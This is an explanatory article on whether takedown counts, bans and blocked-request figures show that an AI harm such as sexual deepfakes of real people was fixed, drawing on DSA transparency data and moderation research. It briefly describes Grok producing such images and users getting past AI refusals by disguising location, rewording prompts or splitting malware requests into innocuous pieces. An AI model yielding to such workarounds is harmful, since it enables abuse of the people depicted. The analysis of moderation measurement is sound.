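# Do takedown counts and enforcement statistics measure whether an AI harm was fixed?

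## What do enforcement statistics count, and what would it mean to fix an AI harm?

An *enforcement statistic* is a count of the actions a company took against content, users or requests, such as posts removed, accounts banned, requests blocked or reports sent to the police. Social media companies have published such counts for years, at first by choice and now, in the European Union, under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the bloc's main law on online platforms. AI developers have begun to publish them too, often soon after one of their systems has caused harm. A large count shows that the company took many actions, but it is much less clear what it shows about the harm. That depends on which stage in the chain of events the company counted and on what "fixed" means.

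### From the model to the removal

In a hypothetical case, a company runs an image tool and a social network, where the tool has an account that answers users in public. Some users discover that if they upload a photograph of a woman they know, such as a teacher, the tool will return a sexual picture of her. Newspapers report it, and a month later the company announces that it has removed 10,000 posts.

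Suppose the full record of that month looked like this. The figures are made up, and an outsider would see only the last column.

| Step | What happened | Enforcement statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It is able to make sexual pictures of real people | None |
| Request | Users ask for such pictures 400,000 times | 2,000 accounts banned |
| Filter | An automated filter stops 300,000 of the requests | 300,000 filter hits |
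| Output | 100,000 pictures reach users | None |
| Post | Users put 40,000 of the pictures on the company's network | 300 reports to the police |
| Views | The 40,000 posts draw 80 million views | None |
| Removal | The company takes down posts | 10,000 posts removed |

A *filter hit* is one occasion on which an automated filter stopped a request or an output. A user who fails ten times and succeeds on the eleventh adds ten hits and still gets a picture. A *takedown* is the removal or blocking of content that someone has already published. Bans, filter hits, reports and takedowns each record something the company did. No enforcement statistic counts the pictures that reached users or the views they drew, which is where the teacher is harmed.

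An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that the harm begins before anybody posts the picture. It separates harms (damage already done) from hazards (the chance of damage later), and it counts a sexual image that a model makes of an identifiable woman as a harm in itself. British law is similar. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, notes in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) that since 6 February 2026 it has been unlawful to create such an image without consent or to ask for one. On that view, the 60,000 pictures that nobody posted to the network matter too. They may be on phones or in a group chat at the teacher's school, and no takedown on the company's network will remove them.

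A *violation* is an item or output that breaks the law or the company's own rules, whether or not anyone caught it. The invented case has 100,000 violations if one counts pictures and 40,000 if one counts posts. Suppose careful reviewers recheck the 10,000 removed posts and find that 9,000 were violations and 1,000 were not, such as swimsuit photographs that women had posted of themselves. *Precision*, the share of the items acted on that were violations, is then 90%. *Recall*, the share of all violations that the company caught, is 22.5% measured on posts (9,000 of 40,000) and 9% measured on the pictures that reached users. A reader can work out the number of violations from the number of removals only by also knowing precision and recall.

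*Prevalence* is the share of all items, or of all views, that are violations. If the network carried 20 million posts that month and they drew 10 billion views, prevalence was 0.2% by posts and 0.8% by views. The share by views is higher because the sexual pictures averaged more views than ordinary posts did. Companies can honestly report either figure, so it matters which one they chose.

### Activity and outcome

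The US statute on performance plans for federal agencies, in govinfo's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, distinguishes an "output measure", which records activity or effort, from an "outcome measure", which assesses results against their intended purpose. "Activity measure" is a safer name for the first, because "output" could be confused with a model's output. A count of ten thousand removals is an activity measure, while the number of people the tool makes new sexual pictures of each month is an outcome measure.

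Activity measures are popular because they take little extra work to produce. A company's systems already log every removal, and counting the logs requires no extra review, according to *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from TSPA, the professional association for people who do this work. The guide also says that companies can use these numbers in public reports to show users and regulators that they are working hard on a large scale. A company can easily increase the volume of content it sends for review by lowering the threshold at which its detectors flag a post, even if users' behavior hasn't changed.

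Prevalence is closer to measuring what moderation is meant to achieve, and TSPA describes it as a premium metric, important but costly. Reviewers have to judge a random sample of all content, most of which breaks no rules. At the invented network's prevalence of 0.2%, a sample of 10,000 posts would contain about 20 violations, too few for a reliable estimate for a single country or week.

*The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, by Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute, a former data scientist in a trust and safety team, separates operational metrics from evaluation metrics. Operational metrics count what passed through the system, while evaluation metrics such as precision, recall and prevalence need a human judgement about whether each decision was right. Davy compares this with crime statistics, where police figures miss unreported crimes and criminologists estimate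 the missing part by asking people whether they have been victims. A platform can check more easily, because it can draw a sample from its own records. That seems right for posts on a network, but a company with an image tool can sample only the pictures its model made, and cannot track them once they are on somebody's phone.

Low enforcement counts are no easier to interpret than high ones. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese makes this point about government regulators in The Regulatory Review's *Compliance is the Bridge to Better Regulatory Outcomes*. A year with no enforcement actions is equally consistent with every firm obeying the rules and with every firm breaking them while nobody checks. He describes regulation as three steps in which the regulator acts, firms change their behaviour, and conditions in the world improve. He calls looking only at the regulator's own actions "merely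 counting beans".

Coglianese also warns that outcomes can improve for reasons unrelated to the rule. American air, for example, became cleaner partly because the economy shifted from manufacturing to services. In the invented case, the number of new pictures might fall by half in the second month because the company repaired its tool, the fashion passed, or users moved to a rival tool. An outcome measure therefore shows whether the harm went down, but crediting the company's fix takes more evidence, such as a direct test of whether the tool still answers the old requests.

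### Four things "fixed" can mean

To the teacher, "fixed" means first that the pictures of her are gone. Takedown counts come closest to measuring this, but they are totals and don't show whether her own pictures were removed. She also cares about what a stranger finds when searching for her name. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, looked up all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. For 26 members, Google still returned results from sites that authorities had already seized. One of those sites, CFAKE, had been offline for nearly four months and still came up for ten members. For 37 members, there were results whose content could no longer be found. The audit shows that search results can remain after a takedown, but not that every result once led to a picture. Some pages may only have used a politician's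 name to attract traffic, and the team found live manipulated images of eight members.

How long the picture stays up also matters to the teacher. TSPA distinguishes response time, which runs from a user's report to the decision, from time to action, which runs from the upload. If the picture circulates for three weeks before she finds out and reports it, and the company removes it a day later, the response time is one day but the exposure lasts 22 days. Shultz and colleagues object to this dependence on victims, who must find and report the material themselves, and want regulators to measure success by prevention instead.

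When the company says the harm is fixed, it may mean that it has closed the route in the news. A route is a particular way of getting the picture, such as a certain wording typed to a certain surface. (A *surface* is one of the ways users reach a model, such as an app, a website, a social media account or a programming interface.) Closing a route is quick, and an engineer can confirm it the same afternoon by repeating the request, but other routes stay open. When Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made sexual images of real people, X responded by blocking certain prompts in some countries. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that the harm falls on the person in the picture, wherever the user is, so someone in a country without the block can make an image of a British woman that reaches Britain within minutes. A user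 in a blocked country can also disguise their location. The block was a real measure, but it should be judged by its *remedy effectiveness*, meaning whether a fix stopped the harmful behaviour, as distinct from whether the company installed it.

A regulator has reason to want a broader fix, in which no surface produces the harm above a stated rate. This kind of fix relies on *safeguards*, which are any measures meant to keep a capability from causing harm, including refusal training (teaching the model to decline), filters, access limits and bans. The harm can count as fixed even if the model could still make the picture with the safeguards removed. The aim is to limit *residual risk*, the harm still expected with the safeguards in place, counting both how often it happens and how bad it is. If the invented company cut its output from 100,000 pictures a month to 1,000, the frequency would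 fall by 99%, but residual risk might fall by much less if the remaining pictures were the most realistic ones or showed children. Setting the rate is difficult because officials won't want to announce an acceptable number of sexual deepfakes.

In the strictest sense, fixing the harm means that the model can no longer produce the picture, however anyone asks and whatever filters they remove. This would most benefit people whom users have not yet targeted and regulators dealing with a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are free to download, because anyone who runs the model at home can leave out the company's filters. Some developers have promised steps in this direction, such as removing nude images from the training data of certain models, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The essay also explains that this is not a complete solution,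 because a user can switch to a model whose developer has not taken such steps.

Fixing the harm in one sense guarantees little about the others. The company could delete all 40,000 posts and still generate 100,000 new pictures the next month. Retraining the model so that it could no longer make such pictures would leave the teacher's picture online.

### When the company's own system makes the content

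The habit of answering a scandal with takedown figures comes from companies that store what other people make. Platform law, as Just Security describes it, assumes that the platform supplies capabilities such as hosting, search and recommendation, and that users supply the content. Content rules therefore remove or label posts and suspend users, but mostly leave those capabilities unchanged.

A built-in image generator does not fit the division. In the invented case, the user typed one sentence, the company's model made the picture, and the company's network published it. Just Security argues that regulation should then target the feature that makes unlawful pictures available on demand, just as product liability law looks at a dangerous design and not only at the injured customer. Each removal deals with a single picture that already exists, so the effort grows with the volume of harmful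 content rather than its risk, and it does not stop the next picture. On this argument, a rising takedown count may mean only that the tool is still running.

The UK's Online Safety Act covers content that users share with each other, whether a person or a machine made it, as Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains. Ofcom could therefore investigate how X had handled the spread of Grok's images. But in February 2026 it announced that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because what a chatbot makes for a single user is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic, and even then the duty is to check users' ages. Ministers called this a loophole. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, thinks the word is too mild because the whole Act is about limiting how widely content travels. Its risk assessments cover how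 easily, quickly and widely material may spread, which is the wrong test for a picture that one user makes and keeps.

There are also reasons not to focus only on repairing the generator. Rei-Anderson points out that a duty to police what chatbots produce could push companies into monitoring private conversations, and could require sites that host downloadable models to vet every one. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay doubts that risk management centred on the model will reduce harm much on its own, because harm also depends on distributors, payment firms, search engines and the law. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reviewed more than 200 incidents and found that harm had so far tracked the general capabilities of models only weakly, and that simple, single-purpose systems had caused a lot of harm. The sample is skewed, however, because the incident database depends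 on press coverage. Takedown counts are still not evidence that a company has repaired its own generator, but even after a repair, takedowns are needed for pictures already in circulation and those made with other people's tools.

Legislators have since begun to cover both. Britain's Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. According to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), it gives companies 48 hours to take down an intimate image once they learn that it was shared without consent, and they must then stop anyone from reposting it. The Act also moves towards bringing AI chatbots under the illegal content rules. Separate offences target the image generators themselves, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). In October the Home Office issued police guidance on these offences, *Making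 or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

The EU went further by regulating the systems themselves. Its AI Act has prohibited nudification systems since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) quotes the test for providers. A system is banned if its purpose is to make these images. It is also banned if its design or capabilities make them a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light. The test does not include the number of posts a company has removed, or set a rate at which pictures may still get through before a safeguard is no longer reliable.

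## What can be worked out from a count of removals, bans or blocked requests?

A count of removals depends on four other numbers. Start with the number of items on the network and multiply it by prevalence to get the number of violations. Multiply that by recall to get the violations the company caught. The company will also have removed some items that broke no rule, and dividing by precision adds those mistakes back in:

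removals = items × prevalence × recall ÷ precision

Suppose a network carries 10 million items in a month, and 0.5% of them, or 50,000, are violations. If recall is 40%, the company catches 20,000 violations and misses 30,000. If precision is 80%, those 20,000 are four fifths of everything the company removed, so it removed 25,000 items, 5,000 of them by mistake. The 25,000 removals it announces don't include the 30,000 violations that stayed up, which are the ones the victims care about.

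The formula follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any filter, good or bad. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a crude keyword filter and ran it over 1.7 million comments from news sites. Human readers had already judged 5.9% of the comments toxic. The filter had a recall of 33% and a precision of 58%, so the formula gives about 57,000 removals, which matches the number the filter made. Every term was known only because people had labelled every comment, which no large platform can afford to do.

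### One known number and four unknowns

The next month, the company might report 12,500 removals, half as many as before, or 50,000, twice as many. The table works backwards from each figure, keeping the network at 10 million items and, except in the last row, precision at 80%.

| Removals reported | What changed since the first month | Violations | Caught | Removed by mistake | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
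| 25,000 | (First month) | 50,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| 12,500 | Prevalence halved | 25,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 15,000 |
| 12,500 | Recall halved | 50,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| 50,000 | Recall doubled | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 50,000 | Violations doubled | 100,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| 50,000 | Precision halved | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

If the count falls to 12,500, the number of missed violations may have halved or grown by a third. A rise to 50,000 is more ambiguous, because the company may be missing 10,000 violations or 60,000. In the last row, the company doubles its count by lowering its detector's threshold, but it catches no more violations and wrongly removes 25,000 more posts.

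Only one thing changes in each of these cases, but several can change at once. If prevalence doubled while recall fell to 10%, the company would again remove 12,500 items, and it would miss 90,000. The count determines only the combined result of the four terms, so any combination of values with the same result fits it equally well.

Companies can also change what counts as a violation. Wei and colleagues point out that a platform may remove more hate speech because users post more of it, because moderation has increased or because the policy has changed. If a company starts counting digitally altered swimsuit pictures as sexual images in March, recorded violations will rise that month even if users post the same things as in February.

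The company knows how many items it carries, and it can estimate precision by having people recheck a few hundred removed posts. Recall and prevalence are harder to estimate because both require a laborious search through posts that mostly break no rules, but once the company has measured one, it can calculate the other. Wei and colleagues found only three companies that published prevalence: Facebook, YouTube and Snap.

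Publishing "accuracy" does not fill the gap, although the DSA requires platforms to report indicators of it. Accuracy ordinarily means the share of all decisions that were right. In the first month above, the company got 35,000 of 10 million decisions wrong, so it was 99.65% accurate. If it had removed nothing, it would have been 99.5% accurate. Wei and colleagues' keyword filter was nearly 95% accurate but missed two thirds of the toxic comments.

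The number of items matters as well. If the network grew to 20 million items and nothing else changed, removals would double to 50,000 and missed violations would double to 60,000, although the company's moderation was no worse. Santoro (2026) makes this point more generally about reports of AI harm in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. If such reports double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or people may be using AI twice as much. Regulators can tell these explanations apart for self-driving cars because they know how many miles the cars drove. Santoro notes that nobody keeps a register of how many deepfakes people have made, but a company that runs an image generator could use its own logs to publish how many pictures the tool made.

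### Blocked requests

The same arithmetic applies to filter hits, with requests in place of items. In the invented case of the image tool, the filter stopped 300,000 of 400,000 requests and let 100,000 pictures through. Suppose for simplicity that the filter stops no innocent requests, and that the company reports 360,000 hits the next month. If users made 480,000 requests against the same filter, 120,000 pictures got through. If they made 400,000 requests again and the company had made the filter stricter, 40,000 got through.

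A fall in blocked requests is no easier to interpret. Suppose the filter stopped 150,000 requests. If half the users had given up, 50,000 pictures got through. If users had instead learned a wording that the filter does not recognise, 250,000 got through. The second possibility is a concern because users share tricks and a filter does not log the requests it fails to recognise.

Some harmful requests also look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes banning accounts that seemed to belong to Russian-speaking criminals who were developing malware. OpenAI's models refused the openly malicious requests. The criminals instead asked for building blocks, such as code to convert a program into a form that runs from memory, and probably assembled them elsewhere. A count of refusals would include the openly malicious requests but miss the ones that were useful to the criminals.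 OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour across an account for this reason. It also says it found no evidence that its models had given these users abilities they could not have got from public sources.

### Bans and what banned users do next

Ban totals count accounts, and one person can have several. A user who loses ten accounts adds ten to the total and may already have opened another.

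The best data on users who return after a ban come from Wikipedia, where volunteer moderators keep records of groups of accounts that they have traced to a single user. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, searched 18,707 such groups for accounts that a user had opened after moderators banned an earlier one. They found 32,661 returns, spread across 8,551 of the groups. These counts don't give the rate at which banned users come back, because the records cover only people whom moderators had already caught running several accounts. They also omit anyone who came back unnoticed, which may be common. Niverthi and colleagues cite a figure from Reddit that its moderators identify only 10% of evaders.

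Before the ban, the typical user who later came back had been active for about 18 days and had made 15 edits. The typical banned user who was not known to have come back had been active for four hours and had made three. Bans seem to work best on people who would not have done much more anyway, but the total counts every ban equally.

AI companies' ban counts also don't show whether the banned groups stopped. OpenAI's 2025 report counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024. One of them, the Russian influence operation "Stop News", returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024, and its operators then also wrote prompts that seemed to be meant for other companies' video generators. Part of a Chinese network kept posting on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI also linked a group it had banned the year before to an operation that its competitor Anthropic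 had disrupted, so one group can add to both companies' totals and still be active. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise reports that such activity seldom stays on one platform and that the people behind it may use different AI models for different stages.

When a whole site closes, its users may move to other sites. In May 2025 MrDeepfakes, then one of the largest sites for fake sexual videos, shut down after a service provider dropped it. A week earlier the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish such images without consent. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on three other sites. For each site, they forecast activity in the deepfake section using a weighted mix of the site's ordinary pornography sections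 that had followed the same trend before the shutdown. They then compared the forecast with what users posted.

Activity rose above the forecast on all three sites. One large forum, which the researchers do not name to avoid advertising it, received about 737 more deepfake posts a week than expected and 111 more newly active contributors. The adult requests section of the 4chan message board received about 3,300 more posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts that the researchers read from that section, 86% asked for fake sexual images, mostly of private people such as girlfriends and classmates. On the third site, posts in the "AI-generated" category rose by about 100 a week, while the "Fakes" and "Celebrities" categories showed no significant change.

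The study is weaker evidence that users moved from one site to another. On the unnamed forum, the rise began in mid-March, weeks before the shutdown, and 4chan had been offline for much of late April. Image generators were also improving, which would make deepfake sections grow faster than ordinary pornography even if nobody had moved. MrDeepfakes had collected about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week, so its former users are unlikely to explain most of an extra 737 a week on a single forum. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro see net growth as well as displacement. Either way, an enforcement count for that month would show one very large site closed, while activity was growing on these three sites.

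Banning works better in other settings. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) studied 165 bans of 101 influencers, comparing each with influencers who were banned later. After a year, Google searches for the banned influencers were down by 63% and visits to their Wikipedia pages by 43%. These measures cover the whole web, so they would include attention from people who had followed an influencer to another platform. Displacement can also help people leave a radical movement. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (Russo, Styzcen and colleagues, 2025) found that when Reddit banned a radical men's community, participation rose in a forum for people trying to leave such movements. Putting the radical community behind a warning page had no such effect.

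Studies of ordinary users are less encouraging. After Reddit banned around 2,000 communities in 2020, 15.6% of the affected users left the site, and those who stayed posted much less and were slightly less toxic (*The Great Ban*, 2024). Reddit's figures could not show what the users who left did elsewhere. Users whom Twitter had banned were five times as active on Gettr, a rival network, as comparable users who still had Twitter accounts (*The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media*, 2023). When internet companies cut off the harassment forum Kiwi Farms, its members moved to the messaging app Telegram, then returned as soon as the forum was back online (*No Easy Way Out*, 2023).

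The effect of a ban may depend on what the banned person loses. A banned influencer loses an audience, much of which does not follow them elsewhere, while someone who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate can switch to another tool. If so, a ban from an image generator should be less effective than a ban from a social network. However, these studies followed forums and networks, and did not track people whom an AI company had banned from a tool.

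### When the count becomes a target

So far the example has assumed that the company counts honestly and has no reason to prefer one figure to another. Suppose a regulator asks it to show progress by removing more posts. The easiest way to comply is to lower the threshold, remove 25,000 more innocent posts and report 50,000 removals, as in the last row of the table. If the regulator instead asks for fewer violations and measures them by removals, the company can comply by searching less thoroughly for violations.

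In a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), the social psychologist Donald Campbell stated the problem as a law. The more people use a number to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. The British economist Charles Goodhart had made a similar observation about monetary policy a year earlier, and people often sum up his law as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". Campbell goes further by claiming that the work being measured suffers too.

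Campbell's main example is the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that the police solve. Some departments raised it by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving the case. In others, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by admitting to more unsolved burglaries, including, in the view of the sociologist whose research Campbell draws on, some he had not committed. When managers at an employment office rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases. Campbell admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal, but there are many similar cases from later decades. Sparrow (2015), in *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization*, lists scandals over crime figures in several American cities, Britain, France and Australia. In Chicago in the 1980s, detectives dismissed complaints of rape, robbery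 and assault as unfounded without investigating them.

Malcolm Sparrow, who teaches regulatory and enforcement policy at Harvard, has long studied what agencies should measure instead. He imagines a police department that reports record drug seizures and a 30% rise in drug arrests while street prices are at their lowest ever. Seizures depend on how much dealers ship and what share the police catch, much as removals depend on prevalence and recall. The low price suggests that plenty is still getting through. For an image tool, the nearest equivalent to the street price would be how little effort a stranger needs to get a sexual picture out of it, which the company cannot change by reclassifying posts.

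Another of Sparrow's invented departments may be doing well despite figures that look bad. Calls about domestic violence have risen sharply and the share of arrests that lead to charges has fallen, but killings linked to domestic violence are down by a third. A campaign that persuades victims to come forward would produce figures like these. For crimes that victims often hide, an effective response usually increases reports at first, and the same probably holds for sexual deepfakes. If a company made its reporting form easier to find, it would expect more reports and takedowns the next month, and the increase would not mean that the problem was getting worse.

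Prevented harm is the hardest to show. For Sparrow, success means spotting a problem early and stopping it before it does much damage. An agency that does this well will make few arrests and report no dramatic fall in crime, because crime never rose. Imagine two companies with the same image model. One tests it on photographs of real people before launch, finds a flaw and repairs it, so it has nothing to remove and nobody to ban. The other launches without testing and announces 10,000 removals a month later. Judged only by enforcement statistics, the second company appears to do more to protect women.

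Sparrow's alternative is for the agency to write up each problem as a case, explaining how it noticed the problem, which measure would show improvement, what it did, what happened to the measure and why it closed the case. OpenAI's threat reports already do part of this. The account of Stop News gives the audience as well as the ban. The operation's main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had drawn more than four reposts. These details are more useful than the total of 40 networks, which doesn't show that the earlier disruption failed to stop the operators or that the harm seems to have been small anyway.

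### What counts are good for

Companies and regulators still have reasons to publish counts. Counts are quick and cheap to produce, as the previous section explained, and outsiders can check them. Each removal leaves a record, so an auditor can count the entries in the log and look at a sample of the posts. Prevalence takes longer to check because it depends on how the company drew its sample and how its reviewers judged each item. Counts also show whether anyone is acting. A company that knows its tool is making sexual pictures of real people but reports no bans or removals should explain why. Sparrow criticizes enforcement totals but would keep them on the police chief's instrument panel. He compares the panel to an airliner's cockpit, where the pilot reads the dials together and treats none of them as a score.

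If precision is known, a count also gives a minimum number of violations, because recall cannot exceed 100%. With 25,000 removals and a precision of 80%, there were at least 20,000 violations. The true figure in the example was 50,000, so the minimum can be far too low, but it is enough to refute a company's claim that there were only a few isolated cases. In many fields of enforcement, nobody can estimate even the rough size of the total. Sparrow (2009) told a US Senate subcommittee that losses from American health-care fraud ran to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and said, "We just don't know the first digit."

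A sudden change in a count is a good reason to investigate, though the count alone doesn't show the cause. If removals fall from 25,000 to 12,500 in a month, there are only a few possible causes, and the company can test most of them within days. It can check whether it changed the rules or the threshold, compare the number of items with the month before, and recheck some of the removed posts. It can also run the new detector over the previous month's removals. If the detector misses half of them, it caused the fall, and about 40,000 violations are probably still up.

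## What have studies of social media transparency reports found?

Social media companies have published enforcement statistics for longer than AI developers have, so outsiders have had more time to check them. In 2010 Google began publishing counts of government requests to remove material or hand over users' data. In 2018 Facebook started a regular report on how often it enforced its own rules, with separate figures for categories such as nudity, hate speech and spam. No law required either report, and each company decided what to count.

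Critics saw the weakness of these counts early. Davy recalls that in 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook to assess its report urged the company to publish precision and recall for decisions by both its software and its staff. The group also wanted Facebook to publish how often users won their appeals, but not as its only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous posts would complicate such metrics, although it already used them internally. Davy notes that more than six years later, it had still not published the metrics the group suggested.

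The DSA then made counts compulsory. Platforms must regularly publish how much they removed, how many users appealed, how quickly they acted and how far they relied on automation. Davy thinks the EU chose these metrics largely because companies were already publishing them. In 2020 the European Commission asked companies which figures their voluntary reports contained, and the metrics listed in that question closely resemble those that became law. Because the metrics are written into the Act, improving a badly chosen one would probably require amending the Act.

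### An unexplained spike in Meta's figures

In late 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, acted on 66.6 million pieces of content under its rules on adult nudity and sexual activity, roughly twice as many as in the quarter before. Davy uses the spike to test how much an outsider can learn from published counts. Users may have posted more nudity, Meta may have caught more of it or, more worryingly, Meta may have begun to remove posts that didn't break its rules.

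If Meta was removing more posts that broke no rule, appeals should have risen. Meta's published figures show that appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy infers that at least some of the extra enforcement hit posts that broke no rule. That seems right, but it doesn't show that Meta had become less careful. Its enforcement actions had also doubled, so the number of mistakes would have doubled even if the error rate hadn't changed.

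Successful appeals can't be used to calculate precision because many people never appeal. Suppose users won one million appeals that quarter (an invented figure). If those reversals were right, at least one million of the 66.6 million actions were mistakes, and precision was at most 98.5%. But if only one wronged user in 20 had appealed, there would have been 20 million mistakes, and precision would have been 70%. Davy adds that some groups of people are much more likely to appeal than others, so the number of successful appeals also depends on whose posts Meta removed. Meta could have estimated precision by rechecking a sample of its actions, but it published no such estimate.

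Almost all the figures the DSA requires are what Davy calls operational metrics, such as removals and appeals. The one evaluation metric is in Article 15(1)(e), which requires platforms to publish "indicators of accuracy" for their automated moderation. It doesn't cover decisions made by people, and Davy considers the information platforms have supplied under it so far essentially meaningless.

Cost alone doesn't explain why companies publish so few estimates of how much harm occurs. According to leaked documents that Davy cites, Meta had estimated that 10% of its advertising revenue came from scammers. The company had therefore tried to measure the harm, not only count the scam advertisements it removed. Meta said the documents gave a selective view, but without a published estimate, outsiders can't judge which account is more accurate.

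### What the EU's database of decisions contains

The DSA also requires large platforms to file a record of each moderation decision they take in the EU, called a statement of reasons. The Commission has published these records in a database since September 2023, so in principle anyone can count the removals without relying on a company's summary.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353.12 million records that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, from 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024. They compared the platforms' reasons for moderating content, the actions they took, the types of content involved, how quickly they acted and how they used automation. They also checked the records against the transparency reports that the same companies published under the Digital Services Act.

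On almost every platform, more than 99% of the records gave a breach of the company's terms of service, not of the law, as the reason. X was the exception and marked all of its decisions as concerning illegal content. Neither pattern is a good guide to what users had posted. A company's terms usually forbid most of what the law forbids, so it can remove an illegal post without deciding whether it is illegal. Platforms could record that a post broke both the terms and the law, but only Snapchat did so, in 12.2% of its records. The database therefore does not show how much illegal material the platforms removed.

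Removals of sexual images are particularly hard to trace. A platform could file one under pornography, the protection of minors, or "scope of platform service", a broad category that includes nudity. It could also add a keyword for image-based sexual abuse, but half of the platforms used no keywords, and about 83% of YouTube's records had only the keyword "other". So a rise in records of image-based abuse might only mean that platforms had begun to fill in the form more fully.

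Comparisons between platforms are also unreliable. Facebook and Instagram belong to Meta, have similar rules and reported the same number of logged-in monthly users in the EU, yet Facebook filed 79 million records in the database and Instagram filed 8 million. Meta's own report, which covers roughly the previous five months, lists more automatic removals on Instagram (75 million) than on Facebook (47 million). The two sources barely overlap in time, and the database includes actions against accounts as well as posts, but moderation on Instagram is unlikely to have changed so much in a few weeks. The two sources were probably counting different things.

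Trujillo and colleagues found further mismatches when they compared the two sources directly.

| Platform | In the EU database | In the company's own report |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 95% of removals automated | 45% of removals automated |
| Facebook | No fully automated decisions | 94% of removed content removed automatically |
| Instagram | No fully automated decisions | 98% of removed content removed automatically |
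| LinkedIn | 85% of violations detected automatically | 99% detected automatically |
| X | 466,400 records in 100 days, none automated | 2.05 million actions in 54 days, most of them automated |

Some of these gaps may come from differing definitions. Meta may have described its decisions as "partially" automated in the database because people check the accuracy of its software. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with that label because no person takes part in the removal itself. X's totals may differ because it left out of the database many accounts it acted against for spam and platform manipulation. Its own report counts about 1.89 million such actions, and the DSA does not require a statement of reasons for deceptive bulk advertising.

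The rest of X's records are harder to excuse. X stated that it had acted on every item on the day a user created it and had never used automation, although according to its own report it used automated detection, and software took 74.3% of its actions against accounts. It also labelled 99.8% of the items as synthetic media, the category that covers content made with AI. Anyone who used the database to count AI-generated material on X in late 2023 would have counted about 465,000 items. The label is probably wrong for most of them, because X's own report for an overlapping period listed mostly violent speech and harassment among the posts it had acted on.

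Some errors did not benefit the companies that made them. Snapchat reported several hundred tips from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national authorities appoint under the DSA, before any authority had appointed one. It seems to have confused them with an older scheme of its own that had the same name. Other problems came from the form companies filled in. It had no option for an account as the target of a decision, so companies put accounts under "other". The field for when a post was created could hold the date on which someone had opened an account years earlier, so the database is a poor source for how long harmful posts stay up. YouTube appeared to take more than 30 days over 70.7% of its decisions, and TikTok appeared to take 89% of its decisions on the day of posting, but part of the difference may come from which dates they entered.

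Earlier studies of the database reached similar conclusions. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Kaushal and colleagues sampled 131 million records from all the large platforms, including shopping sites, and found that the data were inconsistent and could be manipulated. Kaushal and colleagues concluded that the data could not ensure transparency without other checks, because the platforms report on themselves. Drolsbach and Pröllochs examined the database's first 60 days and also found large differences between platforms.

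All of these studies describe the database's first months, when companies had had little time to build their reporting systems, and some of the faults may since have been fixed. The Commission has also introduced a common template for transparency reports, which should make it easier to compare companies' figures. Platforms had to start collecting data for it in July 2025, and the first reports were due in early 2026. But as Davy points out, the act that introduced the template standardised the format and not the definitions of the metrics, so it does not require companies to report recall or the precision of human decisions. If Meta's removals doubled again, readers of the new reports still could not tell which of the same three explanations was right.

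### Platforms that publish prevalence

Companies that publish prevalence come closest to measuring whether a harm was fixed. Facebook, YouTube and Snap measure prevalence by views and estimate it by sampling.

Meta estimates the prevalence of a violation by sampling views of posts and having reviewers judge whether the content broke the rules. If 10 of every 10,000 sampled views showed hate speech, prevalence would be 0.1%, close to the first figure Facebook published for hate speech, in 2020. For some kinds of violation, Meta samples more heavily in the parts of the network where they are common, so that reviewers don't spend nearly all their time on harmless posts. YouTube samples videos to estimate what it calls the violative view rate. It put the rate at 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000.

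If YouTube's range was a 95% confidence interval from a simple random sample, reviewers would have had to judge about 650,000 views to produce it. Targeted sampling takes much less work, but a small company could still struggle to do it every quarter.

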